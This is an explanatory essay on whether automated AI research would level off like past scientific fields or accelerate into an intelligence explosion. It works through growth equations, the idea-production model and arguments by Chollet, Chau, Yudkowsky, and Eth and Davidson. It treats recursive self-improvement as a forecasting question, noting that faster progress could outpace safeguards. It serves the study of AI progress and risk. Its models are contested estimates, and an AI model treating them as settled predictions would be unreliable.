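# Would automated AI research level off as scientific fields have?

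## The question and the growth curves it turns on

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of improving AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments and designing the next model. AI companies already give some of this work to their models, and the leading companies talk of handing over more and more of it. Forecasters disagree about how this would affect the pace of progress. Many scientific fields seem to have grown fast when young, then slowed and in some cases stalled, and automated AI research might do the same. It might also break the pattern, because no earlier field produced discoveries that could take over its research.

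A forecaster who extends today's trend in AI has to decide whether it will stay straight, bend up or flatten, and the data are rarely enough to decide. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had fitted an exponential curve to its measurements of AI capability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve, with one component for base models and another for reasoning, and compared the two forecasts out to 2029. The S-curve fit the data more closely, but it also had more adjustable parameters, so the comparison is only a rough one. More importantly, the S-curve model assumes that progress will flatten unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Someone who expects automated research to keep producing such breakthroughs would fit a different curve to the same data.

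The pace of progress also matters in itself. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve did not change. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect fast progress to leave less time for building safeguards and for laws and labour markets to adjust, and to turn small leads between firms or states into large ones. They also cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would speed up threefold by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 8%.

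### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size. In symbols, dN/dt = gN, where N is the quantity, t is time and g is the growth rate. If g is 100% a year and the growth is added once a year, a quantity of 100 becomes 200, then 400, then 800.

Logistic growth starts out almost the same way and ends at a ceiling. Its equation adds a brake to the exponential:

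dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling. Textbooks often write r instead of g for the growth rate, but r has another meaning in the economics of research. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is close to exponential. When N reaches half the ceiling, the bracket has fallen to one half and the yearly increase is at its largest. After that, the increases shrink. With the same start and the same g as before, and a ceiling of 1,000, the yearly series is 100, 190, 344, 570, 815, 966, 999.

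In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The simplest case is dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant. Each time N doubles, its percentage growth rate also doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI supplies the labour that keeps computers getting faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. A quantity that starts at 100 reaches 200 after two years, 400 after three and 800 after three and a half.

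| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 133 |
| 2 | 400 | 344 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 570 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 815 | no finite value |
| 5 | 3,200 | 966 | – |
| 6 | 6,400 | 999 | – |

After a year the exponential and logistic series differ by 5%, which noisy data would easily hide. The hyperbolic series grows the slowest of the three until shortly before it shoots upward. Early data are therefore a poor guide to which curve a process is following.

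Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the hyperbola's infinity literally. A hyperbola, like an exponential, can accurately describe a long stretch of growth until some limit sets in. The path he finds plausible combines the curves. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed. Its growth rate then climbs as AI takes over the research and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally it flattens, as a logistic curve does. On that path AI research both explodes and levels off, so asking only whether it will level off is too coarse. The dispute is over how soon it levels off and how far AI has improved by then.

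### People, papers and ideas

When people say that a field has levelled off, they may mean the people and money going into it, the papers coming out of it, or the ideas it finds. These are easy to confuse because researchers often use one to measure another. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet complained that believers in exponential progress cite patent counts, which he thought track how many people work in a field and are a poor measure of how fast it advances. He argued that paper counts have the same problem, because if each scientist writes about as many papers as before, the total follows the number of scientists. He thought that resources for physics had grown enormously between 1940 and 1990, while the field had perhaps progressed slightly less than in the previous fifty years. He offered no data for this impression, but the distinction between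 resources, papers and ideas holds whether or not he was right about physics.

Economists face the same difficulty. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that some studies use patents to measure research effort, while others use them to measure its results. A change in patent law can also change the number of patents without any change in the research.

A ceiling on one of these quantities need not be a ceiling on another. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, apply the logistic equation to the running total of papers in a field. K is then the number of papers the field will ever publish, and yearly output is the increase in that total. In the series above, the yearly increases are 90, 154, 226, 245, 151 and 33, so when a field's total follows a logistic curve, its yearly output rises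 to a peak and then falls. Campani and Vaglio tested this on organic light-emitting diodes, a technology for displays and lighting. Papers per year rose to a peak, while patents per year started about five years later and climbed towards a plateau. Inventors were therefore filing patents at close to their highest rate while the number of papers per year was falling.

A field can publish more every year while each paper adds less, and its headcount can stop growing because its budget did, even with plenty left to discover. Whether automated research would level off in the same way depends on why the field slowed. Software that could do the research would relieve a shortage of people, but if the field was running out of ideas, faster researchers would only exhaust them sooner.

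Ideas are also the hardest of the three to measure, and the choice of scale can create a ceiling or hide one. A percentage test score cannot go above 100. Ord gives the example of a system whose reliability rises towards 100% while its average time between failures, another common measure of the same improvement, grows without limit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

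### The idea equation

Growth economists describe the finding of ideas with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, or loosely the stock of useful ideas. In work on AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the speed at which A rises.
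- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ captures duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 3/4, they make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them get in each other's way or find the same things.
- β captures how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. At zero they get no harder, in the sense that a constant staff keeps up a constant percentage growth rate.

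Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ L^λ / A^β. If the staff L stays fixed and β is above zero, the numerator is constant while the denominator grows with every advance, so the growth rate must fall.

How sharply progress slows depends on the parameter values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for technology across the whole economy. With those values, a research staff of fixed size would take 5.3 times as long to achieve each doubling of A as the one before. If the first doubling took 10 years, the second would take 53 and the third about 280. To keep the growth rate steady, research effort would have to grow about ninefold for every doubling of A.

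This slowdown differs from the logistic one because the equation contains no K, so A keeps rising forever, only more and more slowly. A field in this condition may look as if it has reached a ceiling when each advance is just taking more effort. Enough additional researchers can speed it up again, which they could not do if the ceiling were real. With the same λ and β, research effort that grows by 4% a year, close to the average since 1930, keeps technology growing by 1.25% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add a rapidly growing population of AI researchers, technology rises about fiftyfold in a decade, which would take more than 300 years at that 1.25% rate.

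That result depends on treating AI researchers as equivalent to human ones, and on values meant for the whole economy, which may be very inaccurate for AI. The equation is also hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues report that the available data often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort explains none of the progress.

### Recursive self-improvement and the three positions

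With human researchers, L grows as fast as laboratories can hire. With AI researchers, L depends on how much computing power there is and on A, the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In the simplest model, with computing power fixed and the research fully automated, progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort and write it as r.

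Writers disagree about what the term should cover. Cunningham and colleagues found that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others reserve it for full automation. Ord uses it broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon stop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is stricter, requiring each system in a sequence to help produce a successor that is better at making further improvements, for instance because it needs less work to make a comparable improvement. The broad sense has the advantage of leaving open how strong the loop is.

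Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the strong case, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in people, computing power or other outside inputs. The mathematician I. J. Good treated the two as the same thing in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue, however, that even full automation could fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if the loop remains short of some input it cannot make for itself. But *From Grind to Grasp* observes that progress can still speed up over calendar time when each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that enough workers share it.

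Different guesses about the strength of the feedback loop lead to three positions. Chollet argues that a self-improving AI would slow down as scientific fields do, because each discovery leaves harder ones to make, and that only exponentially growing resources could sustain even a steady pace. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, the feedback could well outweigh the diminishing returns, so that progress would accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. The third position is that the speed-up would be large but limited. The economist Benjamin Jones provides a framework for this view in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining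 tasks limit overall progress.

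## The case that automated research will level off as fields do

People who expect automated AI research to level off draw on two arguments, one about a shortage of researchers and one about a shortage of ideas.

### Price's ceiling on scientists

The older argument is that science cannot keep adding people at the same rate. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price observed that the numbers of scientists and scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries, and argued that this had to stop. Another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", a line quoted in David Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*. At Price's doubling times, that increase would take only 66 to 100 years. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, trained scientific workers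 made up about 2% of the labour force, and research spending was about 2% of gross national product. A hundredfold increase in both would therefore require twice the country's entire labour force and twice its gross national product.

Money would run out first. Price estimated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the number of all scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of the number of all scientists. To triple its good scientists, a country would need nine times as many scientists and 81 times the budget. If the country started by spending 2% of its national product on research, the larger budget would be more than it produces.

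Price also thought that science had its own feedback loop. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he calculated that the average paper receives one citation a year and that it takes about 12 citations to make a new paper, so existing papers lead to new ones at a rate of about 8% a year. That loop had kept science growing exponentially since Newton's time, but Price believed that growth was running into a ceiling anyway. He saw it falling short of the old trend from about 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He expected the change from free growth to saturation to take about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, whatever the ceiling consisted of. In *The Big Crunch* (1994), Goodstein dated the end of exponential growth to about 1970, which falls within the transition period Price expected.

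Automation would remove Price's limit on the number of researchers, because a company could run copies of an AI researcher on every chip it can afford. The limit on money would remain, since chips and electricity have to be paid for and research spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, but better algorithms would let the same budget buy more research each year. Price's limit also applies to the amount of research, so it is weak evidence about how much is left to discover. The case that automated research would level off even with plenty of AI researchers therefore depends on a limit on ideas.

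### Chollet's pool of discoveries

François Chollet proposed such a limit in *The Singularity is not coming*. His model starts with a new field that contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers enter the field one after another, and each can put in 100 points of effort over a career. From the discoveries not yet made, each researcher picks the set with the greatest total impact that takes no more than 100 points of effort.

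Chollet ran this simulation 100 times. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, 16% of the roughly 5,000 in the pool. The second contributed 310 and the third 246. The later researchers were just as able and worked just as hard, but the first had already taken the discoveries that were both important and easy.

Chollet concluded from this that science gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress. The slowdown in his own numbers appears milder. In an exponential decline, each contribution would shrink by the same factor, but here the first drop is by a factor of 2.6 and the second by a factor of 1.3. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly as the square root of the number of researchers.

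Impact grows with the square root of effort. Researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most impact per point of effort. By the time they have to accept half as much impact per point, twice as many discoveries have become worth making. On average, discoveries in this larger set have the same impact but take twice the effort, so four times the total effort produces twice the total impact. This pattern lasts until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the pool's impact. Until then, if effort grows exponentially, impact also grows exponentially rather than linearly, but at half the rate.

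Chollet then replaces the human researchers with an AI that studies AI and rewrites itself after every discovery. What it learns makes it faster, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so the total value of even endless discoveries is finite. Chollet makes the AI's speed depend on that total, so its speed also approaches a limit. As it nears that limit, the AI makes discoveries at a nearly steady pace while their value keeps falling, and its rate of progress falls exponentially towards zero. Keeping progress linear would require exponentially growing computing resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same possibility for today's AI, whose progress would be slow if steady gains in capability needed exponentially more effective compute.

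The constant factor matters a great deal here, and the simulation does not support it. Suppose that the AI's speed is proportional to the total impact of what it has found, and that the square-root pattern holds. Each time the total doubles, the AI works twice as fast, but each further point of impact takes twice as much effort, so progress stays steady until the pool is about two-thirds empty. In the idea equation, this is the case where λ is 1 and β is 2, which makes r one half, below the threshold for acceleration. On these assumptions, the AI's progress would not explode, but it would fade more slowly than Chollet thought. He also allowed that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available.

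Real fields do not have a fixed pool, as Chollet recognised. The transistor, for instance, opened up a new field of things to do with transistors. He answered by applying the same model to paradigm shifts. In this version, the pool of possible shifts is finite, a growing number of researchers look for them, and each new shift matters less than the ones before. The supply of discoveries then grows only linearly, even when resources grow exponentially.

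This answer relies on the same assumption as the original model, and nobody knows how many paradigms there are to find. Chollet himself noted that with an infinite supply of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. He had no data for the model and presented it as something from "a random blog".

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become very good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on test data, but doubts that this will produce new kinds of AI. He also expects that thousands of agents running on similar models would come up with similar solutions, so adding agents would mostly add repetition. This is the duplication that λ represents, and it could be worse among copies of one model than among people with different training.

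### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay relies less on a finite pool and more on the claim that recursive self-improvement is already common and does not lead to explosions. His examples include manufacturing robots that help make better ones, empires that gain more means to expand as they grow, and investors who reinvest their gains. Science is his closest comparison to a self-improving AI, and he thinks it has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

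His explanation is that when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold it back. In an interview on the AI Podcast, he gives the example of the internet, which came out of science and let scientists exchange papers and ideas much faster, but did not make science as a whole take off. A newcomer to quantum mechanics now has more to learn before contributing, and needs more expensive equipment because others have already done the cheap experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* adds the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities both grew explosively from 2010 until the market saturated around 2015.

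Chollet also argues in the essay that human problem-solving depends mostly on books, tools and institutions, and much less on individual brains. He even claims that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If he is right, progress could slow with plenty of discoveries left, because smarter researchers would still have to wait for the other things research depends on. The 2017 argument is stronger than the 2012 one in an important respect, because it does not depend on guessing how many discoveries there are to make.

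### Chau's argument from past fields

Brian Chau argues in From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns. He says there have been enough fields over enough time to put the probability of recursive self-improvement, in the sense of a near-infinite explosion, far below 0.01%. He calls the belief that AI will be the exception "AI monotheism".

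Chau does not think AI is special in being able to speed up its own research. Scientists have built microscopes and particle accelerators that made further research easier, and many fields have led to products whose sales paid for more research. Companies also reinvest what they earn, yet they tend to grow only until they have exhausted what they are good at. The best example of lasting exponential growth that Chau can find is the US economy, at roughly 2% a year, and its growth rate has fallen over time.

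He also borrows a possible mechanism from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose tasks differ by many orders of magnitude in the computing power they require, with most near the middle of a bell curve and a few at either end. Exponentially growing computing power would move along that curve at a steady pace, so the share of tasks that computers can do would trace an S-curve.

Chau's premise about diminishing returns has good support. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms also find returns too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, unless additional feedback loops make up the difference.

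The 0.01% figure is much harder to defend. Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explains with coin flips in his reply to Chollet, is one simple way to reason from an unbroken record. If a pattern has held N times without exception, the rule gives a probability of 1/(N + 2) that the next case will break it. To get below 0.01%, Chau would need about 10,000 separate fields, all comparable to AI. But people did the research in all those earlier fields, so we cannot learn from their record what happens when discoveries also increase the supply of researchers. Diminishing returns also don't rule out acceleration if r is above 1.

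Chau also argued that AI was nowhere near self-directed research and that the best systems struggled with cosmetic changes to software. This argument is out of date, and more recent sceptics do not rely on it. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but questions whether even full autonomy would lead to runaway improvement.

### Yudkowsky's reply

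In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky mainly argues that Chollet's evidence does not support his conclusions, rather than making a full case for an intelligence explosion. He broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent history, but he blames human institutions and human brains. Bureaucracies waste effort, no one person can hold all of a field's knowledge, and every new researcher has to learn it from scratch because nobody can copy a trained brain. Automated researchers would avoid at least the last of these problems. Yudkowsky offers little evidence that these are the main reasons science slowed, but Chollet's own example of quantum mechanics, where there is more and more to learn, is partly a problem of this kind.

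Yudkowsky imagines making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that, because of bottlenecks, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still be far beyond anything in the history of science. The factor of 50 is only a guess, but the example shows that Chollet's argument requires bottlenecks severe enough to cancel almost all of the gain.

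Chollet claimed that recursively self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output is enough to refute this. The graph does refute the general claim, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that progress needs exponentially growing resources, because the population, the capital stock and the number of researchers grew along with output.

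Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. He uses it to argue that a single system can outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. But Go is an unusually favourable case. A program can play itself millions of times and learn exactly who won each game, whereas testing an idea about how to train AI can take an expensive experiment with an unclear result. Lambert notes, for example, that users do not always find a model with a lower test error more productive.

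Yudkowsky also accepts that growth must end eventually, since a mind cannot expand faster than light or use more atoms than exist. But he disagrees that limited growth must be harmless, pointing out that a supernova's heat is also finite but not survivable.

### How soon a finite pool runs out

Chollet's model of the self-improving AI can be used to test this point. If the first discovery takes a year and is worth 100 points, and each later discovery is worth two-thirds as much as the one before, the values are 100, 67, 44 and so on, and their total can never exceed 300. This limit is the same for an AI that always takes a year per discovery and for one whose every discovery halves the wait for the next.

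| Discovery | Impact | Total so far | Arrival with no speed-up | Arrival if each discovery halves the next wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 67 | 167 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 3rd | 44 | 211 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 4th | 30 | 241 | 4 years | 1.88 years |
| 10th | 3 | 295 | 10 years | just under 2 years |

Without a speed-up, the AI collects 167 points in two years. If the wait halves with each discovery, it collects all 300 in that time. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but with the halving, progress per year rises by a third with every discovery until the AI reaches it, because the waits shrink by a factor of 2 and the impacts by only 1.5.

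Chollet's formulas give a different result because of how he models speed. He first describes waits that shrink by a constant factor, as in this example, and calls this the intelligence explosion scenario. But he then ties speed to the AI's total knowledge, which has a limit, so the waits stop shrinking. His conclusion that progress fades to zero depends on tying speed to knowledge as well as on the finite pool.

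The halving cannot continue forever in reality either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can become infinite only if the waits add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. With a finite pool, the gains cannot add up to infinity. But a minimum wait need not slow progress much. If the wait in this example could never fall below a tenth of a year, the AI would still make its first ten discoveries, worth 98% of the total, in two and a half years instead of ten.

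If each discovery shortened the wait for the next by a factor of only 1.2, progress per year would fall from the beginning, much as Chollet expected. So a sceptic has to show that the feedback is weak, and a finite pool of discoveries is not enough to show this. Naam argues that it is weak, estimating from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he adds that better data are needed and that he could be wrong.

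## The case that automation will overcome diminishing returns

People who expect automated AI research to accelerate mostly accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree with Chollet and Chau about the supply of researchers. In their view, past fields slowed because their results did not add to their own workforce. A discovery in chemistry may be valuable, but it does not produce more chemists, and the field grows only as fast as it can attract money and students. Better AI software does add researchers, because the same chips can then run more of them.

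Discoveries may have enlarged the workforce before, over human history. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people, which produced hyperbolic growth. The pattern broke down in the second half of the twentieth century, when population growth slowed even though technology kept improving. A loop like this can accelerate growth for a very long time, but it stops if any step in it fails.

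### The condition for acceleration

The idea equation, Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β), shows how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research labour is the computing power available for it, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A:

L = C·A

Putting this into the idea equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

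If C stays fixed, the growth rate changes only with A. It rises as A grows if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and falls if they are below 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is also above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

The equation also implies that when AI does the research, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With a human staff of fixed size, it takes 2^β times as long, because better software does not add researchers. In the table below, λ is 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The first doubling takes one year in every case.

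| Who does the research | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years |
| Fixed human staff | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.74 times | 344 years |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times | 20 years |

With β at 0.5, the AI researchers accelerate despite the same diminishing returns that stall the human staff. With β at 0.8, the AI researchers slow down too, but they still finish ten doublings in a small fraction of the time the human staff would take. Whether AI research would accelerate therefore depends on how steep the diminishing returns are.

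Growth in the table also accelerates slowly at first. The doubling time halves only after ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. If the model held forever, A would become infinite after about 15 years, but for the first few years the curve would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues generalize this condition. They measure each feedback loop by the percentage increase in the speed of discovery when A rises by 1%, and show that acceleration requires the loops to add up to more than 1. If β is 0.5, the existing stock of ideas contributes 1 − β, or 0.5, which is the only contribution in a human field. AI labour adds λ, or 0.6, for a total of 1.1. If β is 0.8, the total is 0.8, which is below the threshold.

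The equation L = C·A assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency always produces 1% more research labour. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, so if the gain produced only 0.5% more labour, AI labour would add 0.3 instead of 0.6, and even the case with β at 0.5 would fall short. On the other hand, AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and the model only includes the fall in running costs. Ord therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. He also points out that it models an explosion in efficiency or labour, and that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

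The mathematician Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. In his basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number, just as C and δ raise the growth rate in the idea equation but do not appear in r. A company could therefore progress very fast with r below 1 by spending heavily, and one whose research had just become self-amplifying might not look unusual for some time.

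### Eth and Davidson's argument

In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson apply this reasoning to AI software, assuming that the stock of chips stays fixed from the day AI can do all the research.

They expect a jump at the start. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training could use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. In 2025 they estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first automated researchers might need a lot of computing power. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computing power needed. Their rough guess is that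 the time AI software takes to double in efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two months.

Progress after the jump depends on r, which Eth and Davidson illustrate with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

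At the break-even point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. In the toy model, where λ is 1, r equals λ/β and is about 0.6 in the version that fizzles and 1.7 in the one that accelerates.

Software could improve quickly at first even if each doubling took longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about thirtyfold in ten months, which they think is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. If r were 3, the same five doublings would take less than two and a half months. Whether r is above 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows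 down in the long run, but in the first year the initial speed of automated research may matter just as much.

Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles, starting with the computing power needed for experiments. Past software progress came while researchers had a growing number of chips to test ideas on, and each new scale of hardware may have opened up new easy discoveries. If the number of chips stayed fixed, no more of these would open up. They reply that more efficient software also lets experiments use less computing power, that AI researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully, and that some improvements, such as better prompts, need little computing power. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

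The GPT-4 example is the most concrete of these replies, but it is a forecast of how a large model would turn out. It does not show that researchers can reliably use small experiments to predict which new ideas will work at large scale. Because of the obstacle, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves it unclear whether progress would accelerate at all.

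The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it. This reply works only if training can keep getting shorter.

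### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Better AI could help design chips and earn the money to buy more of them, so holding the stock of chips fixed makes acceleration harder. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such effects in a model with many research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

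Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the model became infinite within six years. This suggests that feedback could become explosive long before AI had taken over most of the economy. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough, but whether it would do so is a main point of dispute. Standard growth models also assume that any number of researchers can usefully work at once, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

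A version of the condition in Cunningham and colleagues shows how an economic loop could make research accelerate when software feedback alone would not. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, software feedback gives an r of 0.75, below the 1 needed for acceleration. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI also raises a company's revenue by 0.5%, and that the company adds research chips in proportion to its revenue. This loop contributes another 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8, or about 0.38. The total is then about 1.13, so research that would have slowed down on fixed chips accelerates.

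This loop can run without AI transforming the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think it is obvious that AI companies already turn better models into revenue and revenue into chips. Revenue from better AI could pay for larger training runs that produce still better AI, even if algorithms didn't improve. But they expect these larger loops to work more slowly than the software loop. They also warn that AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful for other work. Software progress could then accelerate without faster revenue growth, and the economic loop would add little.

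Companies can also form a feedback loop with each other, since they copy methods, share tools and hire each other's staff. Burtsev shows that this can produce acceleration across the industry even if no company could accelerate alone. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1. An estimate of r from inside one company could therefore miss part of the feedback.

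### The time each round takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better at every moment and could use the gain at once. But AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before it helps with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. His examples range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, through months, for better training methods, to decades, for replacing the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips.

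The generation time determines whether growth in the model can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Under the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time counted in rounds, A becomes infinite after one round if growth is continuous. If the gains arrive only at the end of each round, A is 2 after the first round, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date.

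A vertical asymptote requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds that keep halving, as in Solomonoff's example, meet this condition, and even a small fixed gain per round is then enough. If the rounds instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they still approach zero, but their total length grows without limit, so no finite gain per round, however large, can produce an asymptote.

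The earlier worked example has the same problem. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the eleventh doubling takes six months and later ones take less. If training a successor always took six months, each new AI model after that would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last to keep to this schedule. Reaching infinite efficiency on schedule would require infinitely many doublings from a single round of training.

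Burtsev finds a similar limit in his model. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect could grow by at most 44% a year. To amplify improvements faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

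A wide range of curves grow faster than an exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote. Suppose that an AI system improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued for a year, the system would be about 310 times better than at the start. Its growth rate would still be rising, but the pattern has no date at which growth becomes infinite. Ord notes that many readers of the economic models would take these rising percentages as a sign of hyperbolic growth.

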